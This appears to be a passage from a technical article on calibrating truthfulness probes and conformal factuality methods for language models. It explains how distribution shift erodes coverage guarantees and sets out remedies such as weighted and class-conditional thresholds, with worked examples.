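A true/false probe scores every statement somewhere between the two labels, even one about a city that doesn't exist. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third class, "neither". Its three datasets cover city locations, medicine uses and word meanings, with about 7,000 to 8,500 statements each. The "neither" statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", contain invented names that a model is very unlikely to have seen in training.

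Their probe reads every token of a statement instead of only the last one. They train one support vector machine per class in three stages. The first stage treats a statement as a bag of tokens, at least one of which carries the signal. The second labels the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only in the part that determines whether the statement is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The third trains an ordinary support vector machine on the relabelled tokens. A softmax regression then combines the three machines' outputs into probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither".

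The nonconformity score for a label is (1 − d)/2, where d is the label's probability minus the highest probability among the other labels. If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the nonconformity scores are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.65. The set contains a label if

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1) > 0.1

With 99 calibration items, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The probe abstains unless the prediction set contains exactly one label.

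Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. The table shows scores averaged over the models, computed without conformal prediction so that they include every statement.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
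|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medicines | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Words | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

The city probe performed best on its own dataset but transferred worst, perhaps because its training statements are so uniform. Probes transferred better on chat models (0.77 on average) than on models without chat training (0.68).

When the probes abstained on doubtful statements, their average coefficients on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.63 to 0.82 for the city probe, from 0.76 to 0.88 for the medicine probe and from 0.81 to 0.86 for the word probe. The probabilities therefore still separate easy statements from hard ones after a change of topic. But a high coefficient among accepted statements doesn't measure coverage, and a probe could achieve one by abstaining on most of the dataset. The 90% guarantee applies only to the dataset that supplied the calibration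 statements.

They also added conformal sets to ordinary true/false probes and counted any statement without exactly one label as "neither". This worked poorly on the word dataset, where a difference-of-means probe had coefficients of 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 for the three-class probe. On Llama-3-8B, the difference-of-means probe labelled most of the statements about invented cities "true" or "false". The comparison favours the three-class probe, because the difference-of-means probe had no "neither" examples in its training or calibration data. The results also show that conformal sets don't reliably detect unfamiliar input. Statements about invented cities are not exchangeable with statements about real ones, and an unfamiliar activation can easily lie far along the direction for "true".

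### How shift breaks coverage

The proof relies on the new item's score being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. After a shift, the scores for correct labels may tend to be higher than those in the calibration set, so more of them exceed the threshold than the guarantee allows.

The normal model used for the medical experiments gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. It assumes that a shift only moves the average logits of right and wrong answers closer together. The threshold comes from textbook questions, with α = 10%.

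| Test data | AUROC | Coverage | Answers with a single label | Accuracy of single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook questions | 0.780 | 90% | 53% | 81% |
| Clinical notes | 0.631 | 83% | 47% | 65% |
| MedMCQA | 0.561 | 80% | 46% | 57% |

Coverage on MedMCQA falls only to 80%, although the sets with one label are barely more accurate than guesses. Coverage stays high because more than half of the sets contain both labels and so can't be wrong. Tests for the effect of a shift should therefore also measure the accuracy of the sets with one label.

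Shifting all logits in one direction affects the two classes differently. In the same model, raising every logit by one standard deviation increases coverage on right answers to 99% and lowers it on wrong answers to 61%, so overall coverage depends on the base rate.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest experiment on mismatched calibration data, though it again does not use probes. It tests a method that splits a response into claims, scores each one and removes those below a threshold. The scores came from language models or from smaller models that check whether a reference text supports a claim. For each calibration response, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. With 99 calibration responses and α = 10%, it uses the 90th smallest of these thresholds for new responses. At least 90% of filtered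 responses should then contain no false claims. Only whole responses need to be exchangeable, so claims within a response may depend on each other.

Chen and colleagues tested responses written by small open models, and compared calibrating on 50 responses from the same model with calibrating on 50 human-annotated claims that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. With the GPT-4 claims, the share of responses without false claims could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and it fell significantly on maths problems. With some of the support-checking scorers, the share stayed above the target when Qwen3-4B wrote the responses, but these scorers removed many true claims to achieve this, and the result did not hold consistently for two other models.

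Disagreement between graders, as well as the different source of the claims, could account for part of the drop, because people labelled the GPT-4 claims and GPT-5-nano labelled the others. Small calibration sets also make results noisy. With 50 exchangeable responses and a target of 90%, the true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

The failure in their second experiment has a more direct cause. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones, and the share of responses without false claims fell sharply as the proportion rose. When 25% of the test claims were replacements, adding replacements to the calibration data at a rate of 10% wasn't enough to restore the target share. A rate of 25% or more did restore it, but the stricter threshold left many more responses empty. An empty response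 counts as free of false claims, so the guarantee can hold even when the output is useless.

### Remedies and their conditions

**Weighting for covariate shift.** If only the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the calibration items toward those that resemble the new data can restore the guarantee. Each item's weight is the frequency of such items in the new data divided by their frequency in the calibration data. The threshold is the smallest calibration score for which the calibration items at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, counting the new item's weight in the total. With equal weights, this is again the 90th smallest of 99 scores.

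Suppose the calibration data are 80% geography, as in the earlier example, but the new data are 80% medicine. Coverage with the old threshold would be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. Weighting each medical item by 4 and each geography item by 0.25 brings coverage back to at least 90%, but the 99 calibration items then carry about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones.

Weighted conformal prediction works only if the probability of truth given the input hasn't changed and the calibration data include every kind of new item. A probe calibrated on maths and used on trivia has no relevant calibration items to weight, so only a prediction set containing both labels is guaranteed to include the correct one. The weights are also hard to estimate from activations. The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell calibration items from new ones, but with thousands of dimensions and a few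 hundred items, it can separate them perfectly, which makes the weights useless. Weighting by topic is easier, but it works only if the probe behaves the same way on calibration and new items within each topic.

**Class-conditional thresholds for label shift.** If only the base rate has changed, computing one threshold from the true calibration statements and another from the false ones preserves coverage without any estimate of the new rate. Under label shift, new true statements are exchangeable with the old true ones, and new false statements with the old false ones, so at α = 10% coverage is at least 90% within each class and therefore at any base rate. Each class needs at least nine calibration items at this α, and far more for a stable threshold.

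The accuracy of single labels still changes with the base rate of true statements. Suppose 60% of true statements and 10% of false ones get only the label "true". Then 86% of the statements with that label are true at a base rate of 50%, but only 40% are at a base rate of 10%, although coverage within each class is the same.

New kinds of mistake break the assumption behind these thresholds. In the earlier example with slips and misconceptions, a threshold that includes "wrong" only for answers scored 0.2 would cover 80% of the wrong answers in the original data, but only 60% once misconceptions make up three quarters of the wrong answers.

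Domain-shift-aware methods weight each calibration prompt by how close it is to the new prompt. They don't need a model of the whole new dataset, but closeness is only a proxy for the correct weight. Two prompts can be close because they share a topic, even though the probe is reliable on only one of them. The earlier results on clinical notes suggest that this happens, because the same medical question written in another style can get a very different score.

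Calibrating on labelled items from the new domain restores exchangeability directly, whatever kind of shift occurred. Gu and colleagues, who note that their guarantee doesn't extend directly to shifted data, also test recalibration on prompts from the target dataset. Under their formula, with 25 target prompts and α = 10%, the threshold can let through at most one wrong answer among them. The expected error rate on new prompts is then at most 2/26, or 7.7%. If it reaches that limit, the actual rate varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 200 prompts. A target of 5% would allow no wrong answers among the 25, so a single wrong answer with a high vote share would force the system to abstain on every prompt with an equal or lower share.
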